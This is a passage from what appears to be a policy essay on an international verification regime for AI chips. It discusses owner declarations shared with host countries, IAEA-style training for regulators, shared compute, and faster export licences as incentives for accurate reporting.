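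A country like Malaysia, whose government does not know who imports its AI chips, would benefit most from knowing what is on its territory. If the regime shared owners' declarations with host countries, Malaysia would receive the kind of list it has been asking Washington for, and could more easily show that a missing shipment had never arrived.

Poorer states would need help with the paperwork too. In 2024, Bangladesh, Bolivia, Cameroon and Ghana joined the IAEA's training programme for national nuclear regulators. A chip regime could offer similar training at modest cost, because a country with two or three AI sites needs a few trained officials but no laboratory.

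Access to compute is the largest reward on offer, and the riskiest for the countries that provide it. Scher and colleagues propose shared computing resources so that states can benefit from AI without paying for a complete programme of their own. Harack thinks agreements to share chips can be verified to a degree, but only if the supplier can tolerate the risk of misuse. Faster export licences for countries with complete declarations would be a smaller reward. The United States would give up little by offering them, and it could withdraw them if a declaration proved false.

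Such a reward must be attainable. Rhodium Group notes that the diffusion framework gave countries no way to join the group of allies with unlimited access, even if they aligned with American controls. A government has little reason to keep its declarations accurate if it faces the same limit after doing everything asked of it.
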